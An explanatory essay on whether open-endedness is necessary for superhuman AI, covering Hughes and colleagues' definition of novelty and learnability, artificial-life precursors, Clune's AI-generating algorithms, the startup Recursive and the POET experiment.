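# Is open-endedness necessary for superhuman AI, and could such a system's options be listed in advance?

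## What is being claimed, and where did the claim come from?

Eight researchers at Google DeepMind wrote in a position paper for a 2024 machine-learning conference, *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), that open-endedness "must be a property of an artificial superhuman intelligence". An artificial superhuman intelligence, or superhuman AI, is a system that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. They call a system open-ended if it keeps producing artifacts, such as game strategies, proofs or aircraft designs, that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from.

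They argue that people, individually and as societies, build up knowledge and technology by inventing without a fixed end point, so a system that beats every human at a wide range of tasks must be able to invent in the same way. This follows only if invention is one of those tasks, and much of the later argument depends on whether it is.

### Some terms from machine learning

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data, such as text from across the internet, and then adapt to many uses. The most familiar examples are the language models behind chatbots. Developers normally collect the data before training the model, so nothing the model does affects what it learns from.

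In reinforcement learning, a program, usually called an agent, acts in some environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to get more reward. It has to balance repeating what has worked so far (exploitation) with trying things that might work better (exploration). In self-play, a variant for games, the agent plays against a copy of itself, so its opponent gets stronger as it improves. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined reinforcement learning with self-play and beat the best human players of the board game Go, partly with moves that professionals would rarely have chosen.

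Evolutionary search imitates biological evolution. A program keeps a population of candidates, such as robot designs or pieces of code, makes slightly altered copies of them, scores the copies, and produces the next generation from the ones that score well.

The word "superhuman" comes from a scale that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023 as "levels of AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people over a wide range of tasks. The scale grades performance separately from breadth, which is either narrow or general. According to the summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), performance at level 2 means the 50th percentile of skilled adults, level 3 the 90th, level 4 the 99th, and level 5, "superhuman", means better than every human. A table in *Towards Building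 Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists three narrow superhuman systems: AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the game players AlphaZero and Stockfish. The table calls general superhuman ability "artificial superintelligence" and marks it "not yet achieved".

Sources differ on where to draw the grid's borders. Hughes and colleagues call AlphaGo a narrow superhuman system, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put it one level lower. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object to the split between narrow and general and propose five degrees of generality instead. The definition in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) is stricter than the one Hughes and colleagues use, because it requires superhuman ability "across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity". This matters here because "virtually all tasks" certainly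 includes inventing new things, while a wide range of tasks may not.

### From artificial life to superintelligence

The idea is older than foundation models and began in artificial life, a field whose researchers build lifelike systems, mostly in software, to learn how life works. They were puzzled that evolution on Earth has not stopped. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017), an essay for programmers, compares evolution to a single run of one algorithm that invented all of nature, whereas an ordinary machine-learning program finds one or a few solutions and stops.

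Researchers tried to create something similar in artificial worlds such as Thomas Ray's Tierra, and later Avida, hoping that the inhabitants would grow ever more complex and diverse as they competed. In 1992 Mark Bedau introduced the activity statistics, a set of measurements of how open-ended such a world was. One world, Alastair Channon's Geb, eventually met the highest standard on these measurements. Stanley and colleagues were not satisfied, writing that an onlooker could see creatures learning to chase each other or grow faster, but little beyond that, and nothing close to nature.

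Having a goal was part of the trouble. In this literature, a stepping stone is a discovery that makes a later one possible without resembling it. The precursor of a wing may do nothing for walking speed, so an algorithm that breeds for walking speed discards it. Stanley and Lehman responded with novelty search, which drops the goal and breeds whatever behaves differently from what came before. Starting with simulated two-legged robots that could not walk, novelty search produced robots that, on average, walked significantly better than those from a search that bred for walking.

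That result is striking but limited, because searches of this kind ran out of new ways to walk and stopped producing anything interesting within days. Stanley and colleagues concluded that a fully open-ended system would have to generate new problems as well as new solutions. For example, trees began as a solution to the problem of survival, and their existence made giraffes possible.

The same essay contains early, hedged versions of the claims about AI. The first concerns how to make an intelligent system. Since evolution produced human intelligence, the authors suggested that AI might require open-endedness, and that open-endedness looked like a promising way to get there even if it was not required. The second concerns what an intelligent system is. People invent tasks as well as perform them, which suggested to the authors that open-endedness is "a core component of what we mean by general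 intelligence".

Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, turned the idea into a research program. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) described a "manual path", on which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then face the enormous job of fitting them together. He proposed instead an AI-generating algorithm, which would automatically learn how to produce general AI, including the design of the networks, the way they learn and the environments they learn in. His two main reasons were that learned solutions had replaced hand-designed ones in computer vision and elsewhere, and that Darwinian evolution had already produced general intelligence, so an algorithm of this kind could work. Clune thought either path could produce general AI first and that his was more likely to, but with "high uncertainty". A year later, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020)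 observed in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that questions from artificial life were beginning to influence machine learning.

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) went further than Clune in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*. They argued that a model trained on a fixed dataset can learn only what the dataset contains, and that a fixed simulator limits an agent in the same way. Their running example is a virtual assistant, which would soon fall behind on world events and new products if its developers trained it once and stopped. A learning system therefore has to keep seeking new data at the edge of what it can do. They concluded that increasingly general intelligence arises "if and only if facilitated by open-ended exploration".

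This is an outright claim of necessity, but it depends on an unusual definition. Jiang and colleagues define a generally intelligent system as one that continually improves in the range of tasks it can handle. Such a system needs a continuing supply of things to learn, so the definition already includes much of the necessity they claim. Their argument is much weaker for a system that is already better than people at most tasks and has stopped improving.

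Tim Rocktäschel later co-wrote the 2024 DeepMind paper, which combined this line of thought with foundation models. Earlier open-ended searches had struggled to produce things people found interesting. A model trained on large amounts of human writing captures some of what people find interesting, so Hughes and colleagues proposed using such models to steer the search. They also set a higher target, superhuman AI. Stanley and colleagues had written about general intelligence, Clune about AI "as smart or smarter than humans", and Jiang and colleagues about intelligence that keeps getting more general. An argument that holds for one of these earlier targets may not hold for superhuman AI.

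How widely do researchers hold the view? Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the safety of open-ended agents, cite five works for the statement that open-endedness is key to superintelligence. Two of them are the papers by Jiang and colleagues and by Hughes and colleagues. The other three give it less support than the citation suggests:

- Stanley (2019), in *Why Open-Endedness Matters*, makes the case that open-endedness deserves a place beside AI among the great challenges of computing. That is a judgment about how important the problem is.
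- The 2021 paper by DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team reports experiments on agents that learn to play many different games in a simulated 3D world.
- Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Life*, review what language models and artificial life could offer each other. They define open-endedness and recommend more work on it, but they do not argue that superintelligence requires it.

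So the case for necessity rests mainly on two of the five papers, and Rocktäschel is an author of both.

### The company

Clune and Rocktäschel now have a commercial interest in the idea. Both co-founded Recursive, a startup led by Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, that came out of stealth in May 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). Its launch announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, describes the "fastest path to superintelligence" as AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms. The company plans to begin with AI that improves AI, then move into other sciences. It was valued at $4.65 billion at launch, according to Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS*, and its backers include Nvidia and the venture arm of Google's parent company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Richard Socher's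 startup is teaching AI to build itself*, a December article in Fortune, gives the same account of the company's aim.

In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune uses "self-improving AI" as another name for AI-generating algorithms, so he evidently sees the company as a continuation of his 2019 proposal. He calls the risks tremendous but expects the benefits to outweigh them, and he believes that people will build self-improving AI whether or not he takes part. The papers came out years before the company launched, so it does not discredit them. But its founders now say that open-ended algorithms are the quickest way to superintelligence, and they have a commercial interest in that claim.

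### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Recursive's announcement is about speed, Jiang and colleagues wrote about necessity, and the sentence from the DeepMind paper is about what a superhuman AI would be like. A small thought experiment for each claim shows how one could be true while another is false.

The definitional claim is that any superhuman AI is itself open-ended. This could be true even if an open-ended process were neither the only way to build such an AI nor the fastest. Suppose an AI must be endlessly inventive to outperform people in every area, and a laboratory builds the first such AI by training a model once on a fixed dataset. The finished model keeps producing surprising theorems and medicines for as long as people observe it. The definitional claim would then be true, even though the model came from an ordinary training run that ended.

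The construction claim is that superhuman AI can only be built by an open-ended process. Suppose that only a long search that keeps inventing its own problems can produce superhuman AI, and that the search produces a fixed program. The program does every existing job better than any human, and always in the same way. Once observers have learned its habits, they have nothing more to learn from it, so the definitional claim would be false even though the construction claim is true.

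The fastest-route claim is that an open-ended process is the quickest way to superhuman AI, though others may exist. If the open-ended search reaches that same fixed program in ten years and engineers working by hand reach it in thirty, then only this claim is true. (The independence is not perfect. If the construction claim is true, every route is open-ended and the fastest one is too, so the fastest-route claim holds trivially. It tells anyone something useful only when there is a rival route to compare.)

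All three claims appear within a few pages of each other in the paper by Hughes and colleagues. The definitional claim is in the sentence about what "must be a property" of superhuman AI. The closest they come to the construction claim is their belief that scaling up models on passively collected data "will not be enough to reach ASI" (their abbreviation for superhuman AI). That rules out only one rival method. They also grant that a sufficient dataset could exist in principle, and doubt only that anyone could efficiently collect it beforehand. Finally, they expect "the fastest path to ASI" to combine foundation models with open-ended algorithms, but this claim doesn't by itself support the other two.

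### What depends on the answer

Much safety planning starts with a list of what a system might do, such as helping someone make a weapon or deleting a user's files. Developers and regulators use the list to decide what to test for and what to guard against. Sheth and colleagues point out that failures are hard to list in advance when a system keeps producing things beyond its design specifications. Hughes and colleagues advise decision-makers to be ready to adapt governance "rapidly and retrospectively", that is, after the new artifacts have appeared.

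Whether open-endedness prevents such a list is a separate question, but if it does, the consequences depend on which claim is true. If the definitional claim is true, every superhuman AI has this problem, however its makers build it. If only the construction claim is true, the surprises come while the system is being built, and people may still be able to examine the finished system and list what it can do. If open-endedness is only the fastest route, a slower one exists whose results might be easier to predict, and developers and governments would have to decide how much delay that predictability is worth.

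## What makes a system open-ended?

All three claims use the word "open-ended". Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, counted more than 200 machine-learning papers from 2022 that used the term "open-ended learning", and noted that hardly anyone had tried to define it formally. The oldest use they found in writing about intelligent machines dates from 1969, when A. V. Reader argued that people can master an endless range of tasks, and that a machine could keep passing for human only if it was open-ended too. This is an early form of the definitional claim, and Reader simply took "open-ended" to mean infinite.

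Hughes and colleagues proposed a more exact definition. It formalizes a remark by Lisa Soros, a co-author of the 2017 essay on open-endedness, that people who watch an open-ended system will be "surprised in a way that makes sense in retrospect". A system is open-ended to an observer if and only if it meets two conditions, novelty (the surprise) and learnability (the making sense in retrospect).

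### The definition, step by step

A system produces artifacts one after another. After seeing the first t artifacts, an observer predicts a later one, artifact T, which may be the next or one far in the future. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how far the prediction is from the actual artifact. Since the system may involve chance, the definition uses the expected loss, E[ℓ(t, T)], which is roughly the average loss the observer would get from watching many identical copies of the system.

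Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research student who follows another laboratory's papers, each of which is an artifact. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose she takes a 96-question quiz about each paper before reading it, and her loss is the number of questions she gets wrong.

The novelty condition is:

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T : E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

If the student stops reading after any number of papers and learns nothing more, then for every later paper there is a still later one that she would predict less well. Hughes and colleagues compare this to the economist George Shackle's idea of "potential surprise", which is how surprised someone would be by an event if, when it happened, they still saw the world as they see it today. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and today's particle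 physics harder still.

The learnability condition is:

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T : E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

This time, the paper stays the same and the student reads more of the papers that came before it. The more of them she has read, the fewer questions she should get wrong.

Here is a set of losses that meets both conditions:

| Papers read so far | Wrong answers on paper 4 | Wrong answers on paper 5 | Wrong answers on paper 6 |
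|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 90 | 93 |
| 2 | 72 | 84 | 90 |
| 3 | 48 | 72 | 84 |

The numbers increase along each row because later papers are harder for a student who has stopped reading. They decrease down each column because a student who has read more does better on the same paper.

The table is more regular than it has to be. Novelty requires only that some later paper is harder, so a row may dip as long as it keeps reaching new highs. Learnability is much stricter. Every extra artifact has to help with every artifact after it, so a single irrelevant paper from the laboratory would disqualify the whole series. Hughes and colleagues admit that the condition is "rather strict" and suggest a weaker one, under which a longer history may fail to help as long as this is unlikely.

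### What the novelty condition leaves open

The losses in the table come from halving the gap between the student's score and 96 with each later paper, so the top row continues with 94.5, then 95.25, and so on, always rising but never reaching 96. This sequence meets the novelty condition forever, even though her results barely change after the first few papers. A system can therefore keep getting harder to predict even if the difficulty is bounded, as it must be when the loss function has a maximum, like a quiz score.

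A student who keeps reading may not notice even this much. In the table, she gets 48 answers wrong on paper 4 after reading three papers. By the same rule, she gets 48 wrong on paper 5 after reading four, so each new paper surprises her no more than the last.

Other losses fit the definition even though the surprise fades. Suppose an observer who has seen t artifacts has an expected loss of 1/t − 1/T on artifact T. This loss rises as T grows and falls as t grows, so the system is open-ended. But after 100 artifacts the loss stays below 0.01 however far ahead the observer looks, and after 1,000 it stays below 0.001. Anyone who watches for long enough can predict the rest of the system's output almost perfectly. What a loss of 0.001 means in practice depends on the system, and for one that designs viruses, a small error might matter a great deal. So we can't tell how much surprise is left in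 a system just from knowing that it is open-ended.

Hughes and colleagues also define open-endedness in terms of compression, replacing the observer's loss with the number of bits needed to describe an artifact, given the earlier ones. They conjecture that the two definitions are equivalent under suitable conditions. The definitions differ in at least one way. A loss can keep reaching new highs while staying below a ceiling, but a description length that keeps reaching new highs must grow without limit, because bits come in whole numbers.

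### Two television sets

The definition has two conditions because of a problem that researchers had with curious agents, which earn reward for finding things they cannot predict. Such an agent can get stuck in front of a source of random noise, because noise is always unpredictable. Hughes and colleagues use two imaginary televisions to show how their definition avoids this.

The first television shows pure noise. A viewer's predictions improve at first as she learns that every pattern of dots is equally likely, but then there is nothing left to learn. The exact dots remain unpredictable, but no frame is harder to predict on average than any other. In terms of the table, the values stay the same along each row, so the television fails the novelty condition.

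The second television also shows noise, but now and then someone switches it to a channel with a different, arbitrarily chosen kind of noise. Each switch may well surprise the viewer. But the old channels don't help her predict the next one, so a longer history doesn't help, the columns do not fall, and this television fails the learnability condition.

### The choice of observer

Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer, whom the definition does not specify. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse may find every design new but cannot learn from any of them. An alien with a vast knowledge of aerospace understands the designs easily but finds nothing new in them. A human student of aerospace engineering finds them both new and learnable, so of the three, the system is open-ended only to the student.

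Hughes and colleagues put human observers first for practical purposes, since the point is to make things that are valuable to people. They still allow any observer, so that the definition can cover biological evolution, which went on for billions of years without human observers, and systems that exceed human abilities. Companies, governments and AI systems can also be observers. A system can also observe itself, as AlphaGo did in self-play.

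The observer also decides what counts as interesting, by choosing the loss function. The research student ignores a paper's font but pays close attention to a method that outperforms all earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues also require the observer to choose the loss function without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise she could discard the system's artifacts, invent her own, and call the system open-ended because hers were novel and learnable.

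A system can therefore stop being open-ended to someone without changing its behavior. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, surprises an average Go player earlier in its training than it surprises an expert. At some point it also stops being open-ended to the average player, because she can no longer work out how its strange moves might improve her own game. An observer who already knew perfect play would never find AlphaZero novel. Hughes and colleagues write that open-ended systems stay open-ended only while they can "educate" their observers. The claim that any superhuman AI must be open-ended is therefore incomplete unless it specifies an observer.

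### For how long?

Because no one can watch a system forever, Hughes and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of open-endedness by how long it lasts. A system is infinitely open-ended to an observer if it stays open-ended no matter how long the observer watches, and finitely open-ended if it stays so only up to some time horizon.

How long a system stays open-ended can depend on the observer as well as the system. Suppose someone reads through a fixed copy of Wikipedia in order of difficulty. Every so often an article is more surprising than any before it, and the earlier articles help with the later ones, so the reading is open-ended for a while. Eventually her memory fills up and she starts to forget. Once she has forgotten what a derivative is, the article on the chain rule gets harder again, and learnability fails. If she reads only about a narrow subject, such as elliptic curve cryptography,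 she runs out of articles before her memory fills up, and novelty fails.

The finite version has to be read more loosely than Hughes and colleagues state it. In any finite series of artifacts, one is the hardest to predict and no harder one comes after it, so no finite run can literally meet the novelty condition. Hughes and colleagues presumably mean that artifacts harder to predict than any before them keep appearing until about the time horizon. This is reasonable to look for, but it requires a judgment about how often such artifacts have to appear.

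### Test cases

Hughes and colleagues apply their definition to several real systems. They count AlphaGo as open-ended, treating the strategies it played over the course of training as its artifacts. Its unusual moves showed that these strategies were new to expert players. The strategies were also learnable, because people who studied AlphaGo's play did better against it. But AlphaGo kept finding strategies that beat a person who had learned from the earlier ones. The same reasoning applies to other systems trained by self-play, for games such as chess, StarCraft II and Diplomacy.

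This is persuasive as a description of what happened in Go, but the evidence is about playing better, while the definition is about predicting later artifacts. A player who wins more often after studying AlphaGo has learned something from it. That doesn't show that she can predict its later strategies more accurately, still less that there will always be a later strategy that is harder to predict. Hughes and colleagues report no measured prediction losses for AlphaGo or any of their other cases.

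The AlphaGo family also shows that an open-ended system can leave large parts of a problem unexplored. Researchers searched reimplementations of AlphaZero for weaknesses and found winning strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn. Hughes and colleagues conclude that novelty and learnability "give no guarantee of coverage".

The next case is AdA, a DeepMind agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world called XLand2. The world offers 25 billion task variants with different landscapes and games, and training favors the tasks the agent can learn most from. The artifacts are copies of the agent saved at different points in training, and the observer tries to predict what each copy will be able to do. Over time, the agent can handle more kinds of tasks that it never trained on, some without any practice. The training moves through tasks in an order that people can understand, so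 an observer can follow how the agent's skills build up.

AdA's novelty starts to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of tasks and the limited size of the agent's neural network, and they expect that with ten times more computing power AdA would "almost certainly" no longer be open-ended. They therefore call it finitely open-ended with a time horizon of about one month. This is the most informative of their cases because it shows that an agent can learn more or less everything there is to learn from 25 billion task variants, more than any person could look through.

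Hughes and colleagues reach a similar verdict on POET, a system that evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that run them. Small random changes make the courses unpredictable, but because each change is small, a course's ancestors are a good guide to its current form. The researchers expect POET to level off too, once its agents can cross every terrain the program can represent.

So of the artificial systems they count as open-ended, one has begun to level off and another is expected to. AlphaGo is harder to judge, but they give no evidence that it would keep surprising experts indefinitely. The definition is supposed to separate long runs from endless ones, so these cases don't count against it. But they leave biological evolution and human culture as the best examples of lasting open-endedness, as they were for the artificial-life researchers decades ago.

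Hughes and colleagues use foundation models as their negative example. They say that a model trained on fixed data is not open-ended to any observer who can model that data, for the same reason that the noisy television is not. It may look open-ended to a person, who cannot remember all of the material. They also grant that developers retrain their models on new data, and that users' prompts could in principle let a model combine ideas endlessly if something outside the model checked the results.

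### Rival definitions

Sigaud and colleagues had published a simpler definition the year before. They call a process open-ended to an observer if, at every moment, it will later produce something the observer considers new. They prove that such a process must produce infinitely many different things, because however many it has produced so far, at least one more will follow. A system that can make only a finite number of things, even 25 billion, is therefore never open-ended by this definition. Constant change is not enough either, since a system could switch among the same few strategies forever.

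They acknowledge that their definition includes some trivial cases. A program that counts upward from 1 always reaches a new number. A robot that aims for higher and higher speeds, each a little closer to its top speed, always has a new target. To exclude such cases, they suggest that the observer could insist that new things be "substantially" or "interestingly" new, or the definition could require the process to invent new kinds of goals as well as new goals.

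Hughes and colleagues replaced the observer's opinion of what is new with a prediction loss. This excludes the counting program, because an observer who has spotted the pattern predicts every later number correctly. It also excludes the noisy television, which a lenient observer might call endlessly new because no two frames are the same. The robot is harder to exclude because Hughes and colleagues set no minimum for how much newer something has to be. Its speeds approach a maximum without reaching it, and a prediction loss can do the same, as the quiz scores above do.

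An older account comes from artificial life and asks a different question. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, wanted to know what an artificial world needs if evolution in it is to keep producing new things. They proposed four conditions:

- Creatures must meet some nontrivial minimum standard before they can reproduce, so that the population cannot decay into something trivial. On Earth the standard is having working reproductive machinery.
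- New creatures must create new ways of meeting that standard, as trees did for giraffes. No human designer could think up an endless supply of them.
- Creatures must decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world. Anyone who decided for them would have to foresee opportunities that do not exist yet.
- The way the world represents its creatures must not limit how large and complex they can become.

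Soros and Stanley deliberately left out any ranking of creatures by how good they are, so as not to discard stepping stones to later ones.

Soros and Stanley tested one of the conditions in Chromaria, a world they designed. Each creature there is a colorful shape that gets one attempt to plant itself in a spot matching its colors. Only those that succeed can reproduce, and each one that does plant itself adds its colors to the world, which creates new spots for others. When they ran Chromaria without that condition, evolution stagnated. The result is promising, but it covers only one condition in one world, and they said that the other conditions still needed testing and that all four together might not be enough.

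Hughes and colleagues say their definition overlaps with these conditions, and they call learnability a generalization of the minimum standard. The second claim seems a stretch, because a standard for reproduction keeps creatures from becoming trivial but does not make later creatures easier to predict from earlier ones. It is more natural to read Soros and Stanley as describing what causes open-endedness, and Hughes and colleagues as describing how an observer would recognize it. The two accounts fit together reasonably well for AdA. AdA is not an evolving population, but its tasks were all set at the start, and Soros and Stanley predict that a world whose opportunities are fixed from the start will run out of new things.

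Stepney (2025), in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, favors a stricter standard from Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues. It uses a model of the system, which describes the kinds of thing the system contains and how they behave. A new instance of a known kind is a variation. An innovation, such as a new kind of thing, requires a change to the model, and a transformation requires a change to the concepts in which the model is written. Under this standard, only a system that keeps producing innovations and transformations is open-ended. Stepney concludes that many simulations cannot qualify, because their fixed code determines in advance what they can explore. She thinks a program would need to be able to rewrite itself.

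By this standard AlphaGo would probably not qualify, since the rules of Go fix the possible strategies before training begins. The disagreement is about substance as well as wording. Hughes and colleagues count a system as open-ended if an observer cannot foresee where in a space of possibilities it will go next, while Stepney requires the space itself to grow.

### Can anyone measure it?

Confirming by observation that a process is endless would take forever, so Sigaud and colleagues suggest counting the new goals an agent discovers over time and extrapolating the curve. The agent is open-ended if the curve keeps climbing, even as slowly as a logarithm, and not if it flattens toward a fixed number. This is sensible, but a slow climb and an approaching plateau can look alike for a long time. For example, someone who stopped watching AdA after two weeks might have extrapolated wrongly.

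Stepney and Hickinbotham (2024) argue in *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness* that trying to quantify open-endedness "misses the point" because any measure relies on a model of how the system behaves. An open-ended system will eventually do something outside that model, and the measure will then no longer apply. They would rather researchers study the mechanisms that produce open-endedness.

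Stepney and Hickinbotham's evidence comes from eight long runs of Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which strings of code copy one another. The runs were originally meant to test whether spreading the strings out in space protects them from parasites. It did, but the strings and their parasites also entered an arms race and evolved a range of unexpected tricks. Stepney and Hickinbotham began with general-purpose measures and then had to develop new ones for some of these tricks, so they still see a use for measurement. As Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024) summarize it in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, researchers need to start with general measures and then move on to ones made for the particular system.

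Researchers have not agreed on what makes a system open-ended. Channon and colleagues report considerable agreement on the outward signs of open-ended evolution, chiefly a continuing supply of useful new features and growing complexity, but less agreement on what produces it. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) supports Stepney and Hickinbotham, and points out that some of the measures in MODES, a well-known proposal, make sense only in the artificial world Avida. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025), a study of another artificial world, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same dispute and argues for concrete definitions and robust measures. In AI safety research, Sheth and colleagues adopted Hughes and colleagues' definition almost unchanged because it suits machine learning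 and ties each risk to a particular observer.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge the objection but explicitly disagree. They reply that once someone has chosen an observer, open-endedness is an objective property that people can prove theorems about and study experimentally. For example, one can test whether a system is open-ended to humans by measuring how well they predict it. They also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree, if being reasonable means approximating Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that weighs every computable explanation and favors the simpler ones. For practical use, they propose asking people or language models to rate artifacts for novelty and learnability, or training a program to predict the artifacts and recording its losses.

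This is a good answer to the worry that open-endedness is subjective, but a weaker one to Stepney and Hickinbotham, who worry that a system will outgrow any measure chosen beforehand. The observer in the definition keeps learning, but her loss function stays the same, and she had to choose it without knowing anything about the system. Suppose the research student's quiz is about chemistry, and the laboratory gradually turns to building instruments. Her quiz will miss the most important new thing the laboratory is doing. She could avoid this by trying to predict every detail of every paper, but then irrelevant details such as fonts would count too. Or she could write a new quiz, much as Stepney and Hickinbotham developed new measures for Stringmol. But her scores from before and after the change would then be on different scales, and both conditions in the definition require comparing scores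 on the same scale.

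## Does the proposal for AI-generating algorithms require open-endedness?

An AI-generating algorithm does not have to be open-ended, as Clune says in the paper that introduced the idea. He argues that open-ended search is the most promising way to do the hardest part of the task. Hughes and colleagues draw on the same reasoning when they argue that superhuman AI needs open-endedness.

### The manual path and the three pillars

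Clune lists more than fifty parts that researchers might have to find on the manual path, from types of memory to ways of planning ahead, and he calls the list very partial. Combining the parts may be even harder. A part that works well with some parts can fail with others, and engineers would have to debug a machine with dozens or hundreds of parts that they don't fully understand. The most ambitious combinations Clune knew of had about six to thirteen parts. He thinks that completing the manual path might take something like the Apollo program, while academic science rewards small teams that publish a few papers a year.

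The model for his alternative, an algorithm that learns all this for itself, is computer vision. Programmers first tried to write the rules for recognizing objects by hand. Later they designed detectors for edges and textures and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. From about 2012, neural networks learned the whole task from data and did it better. Clune expects the same thing to happen to the machinery of machine learning itself, through three lines of research that he calls pillars:

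- **Learned architectures.** A program, rather than a person, searches for the best way to connect the parts of a neural network. By 2019 such searches had already beaten human designs on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.
- **Learned learning algorithms.** An inner loop lets a network practice a new task, and an outer loop changes the network so that it learns the next task faster. On Earth, evolution was the outer loop and an animal's learning during its lifetime was the inner one.
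- **Generated environments.** The algorithm invents the worlds, tasks and rewards on which its agents train.

Clune considers generating environments the hardest of the three and the least studied. A network that is learning how to learn needs to practice on the right tasks in the right order, and that order depends on what the network can already do. Clune wants the algorithm to choose the tasks and their order, but then the environment generator needs its own reward, and he admits he doesn't know what that should be.

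He suggests rewarding an environment if agents trained in earlier environments learn it faster than beginners do, but still have something to learn there. This would exclude worlds that are too easy or are hard for arbitrary reasons. Five years later, Hughes and colleagues proposed a similar pairing of learnability and novelty.

### Why not aim straight at intelligence?

The three pillars don't require an open-ended search. The environment generator could be rewarded when its environments produce agents that do better on a fixed test. Clune calls this the target-task approach. He thinks it is useful when the learner is already close to the goal, but he expects it to fail for a goal as distant as general intelligence.

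One difficulty is that nobody agrees on how to define or measure intelligence. Even with a perfect measure, the reward would give no guidance for most of the search. Clune borrows an example from Stanley and Lehman, who imagine someone trying to breed human intelligence by giving IQ tests to bacteria. Every bacterium scores zero, so the breeder has no way to choose which ones to keep. The test becomes useful only once the breeder has something about as clever as a child.

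Clune considers a misleading reward a worse problem than one that gives no feedback. For example, an agent rewarded for getting closer to a maze's exit may walk into the dead end nearest the exit and stay there, because leaving would first take it farther away. Researchers call this a local optimum, a position better than everything near it but worse than the best one.

Stanley and Lehman made the general argument, which also motivates novelty search, in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. The stepping stones to an ambitious goal often score no higher on progress toward it than earlier attempts, so a search that keeps only improvements discards them.

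Clune's examples come from technology. A company that rewarded its engineers for heating food faster would not have invented the microwave oven, which came out of research on radar. Similarly, a search for fuels that each gave off a little less carbon than the last would not have led to nuclear power, which he traces back to Einstein's curiosity about light.

These examples show that the route to an invention can be impossible to see from the start, not that the people along the route had no goals. The magnetron in a microwave oven exists because radar engineers were trying to detect aircraft. So the history of technology supports pursuing many goals at once, and letting solutions move between them, at least as well as it supports having none. Clune's position is closer to this than the slogan about abandoning objectives suggests. He thinks rewarding novelty alone is unlikely to be enough,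 and he prefers searches that keep many different kinds of solution and try to improve each kind.

The example of the bacteria is also dated. Language models trained on human writing can already answer questions from tests written for people, so a reward based on such tests now provides a training signal. Such a reward could still mislead, since a model could keep improving at tests without getting any closer to inventing things.

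### POET, step by step

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, by Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), with Clune and Stanley as senior authors, is the experiment that tested these ideas most directly. It simulated a two-legged walker crossing a two-dimensional landscape of stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground. The walker earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230.

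POET starts with one course, which is level ground, and one agent, which is a neural network with random settings. It then repeats three steps:

1. **Make new courses.** Once an agent scores at least 200 on its course, POET can copy the course and change it at random, for example by widening the gaps. It tries the agent on the new course and discards the course if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). It gives priority to courses unlike those it already has. When there are more than 20 active courses, it retires the oldest.
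2. **Train each agent on its own course.** Any reinforcement learning method would do. Wang and colleagues used one called evolution strategies.
3. **Try agents on each other's courses.** If an agent from another course does better than the current one, a copy of it takes over.

The training step uses this rule:

θ_new = θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σᵢ E(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

Here θ is the list of numbers that defines the agent's network. The program makes n slightly different copies (512 in this experiment) by adding random noise εᵢ, scaled by σ, to those numbers. It runs each copy on the course to get a score, E. The sum gives more weight to noise that led to high scores, and α sets how far θ moves in the resulting direction. This method searches only near the current network, so it can get stuck in the way Clune describes.

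The transfers helped one early agent walk better on level ground by letting it train for a while on a course with stumps. The agent had first learned to cross level ground in a crouch. At step 400, POET made a version of the course with small stumps, and a copy of the agent began training there. The copy kept tripping until it learned to stand up and jump. At step 1,175, POET moved the copy back to the level course, where it went on to score 349. With the same amount of training, the original agent reached only 309, and 3,000 further steps on level ground didn't change its walk in any important way.

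To test whether such detours were necessary, Wang and colleagues looked for more direct solutions to courses that POET had solved. They first trained agents from scratch on five of these courses, five times each. The best score on any course was 39.6, far below the 230 needed. The agents typically learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and freeze, which avoided the penalty for falling.

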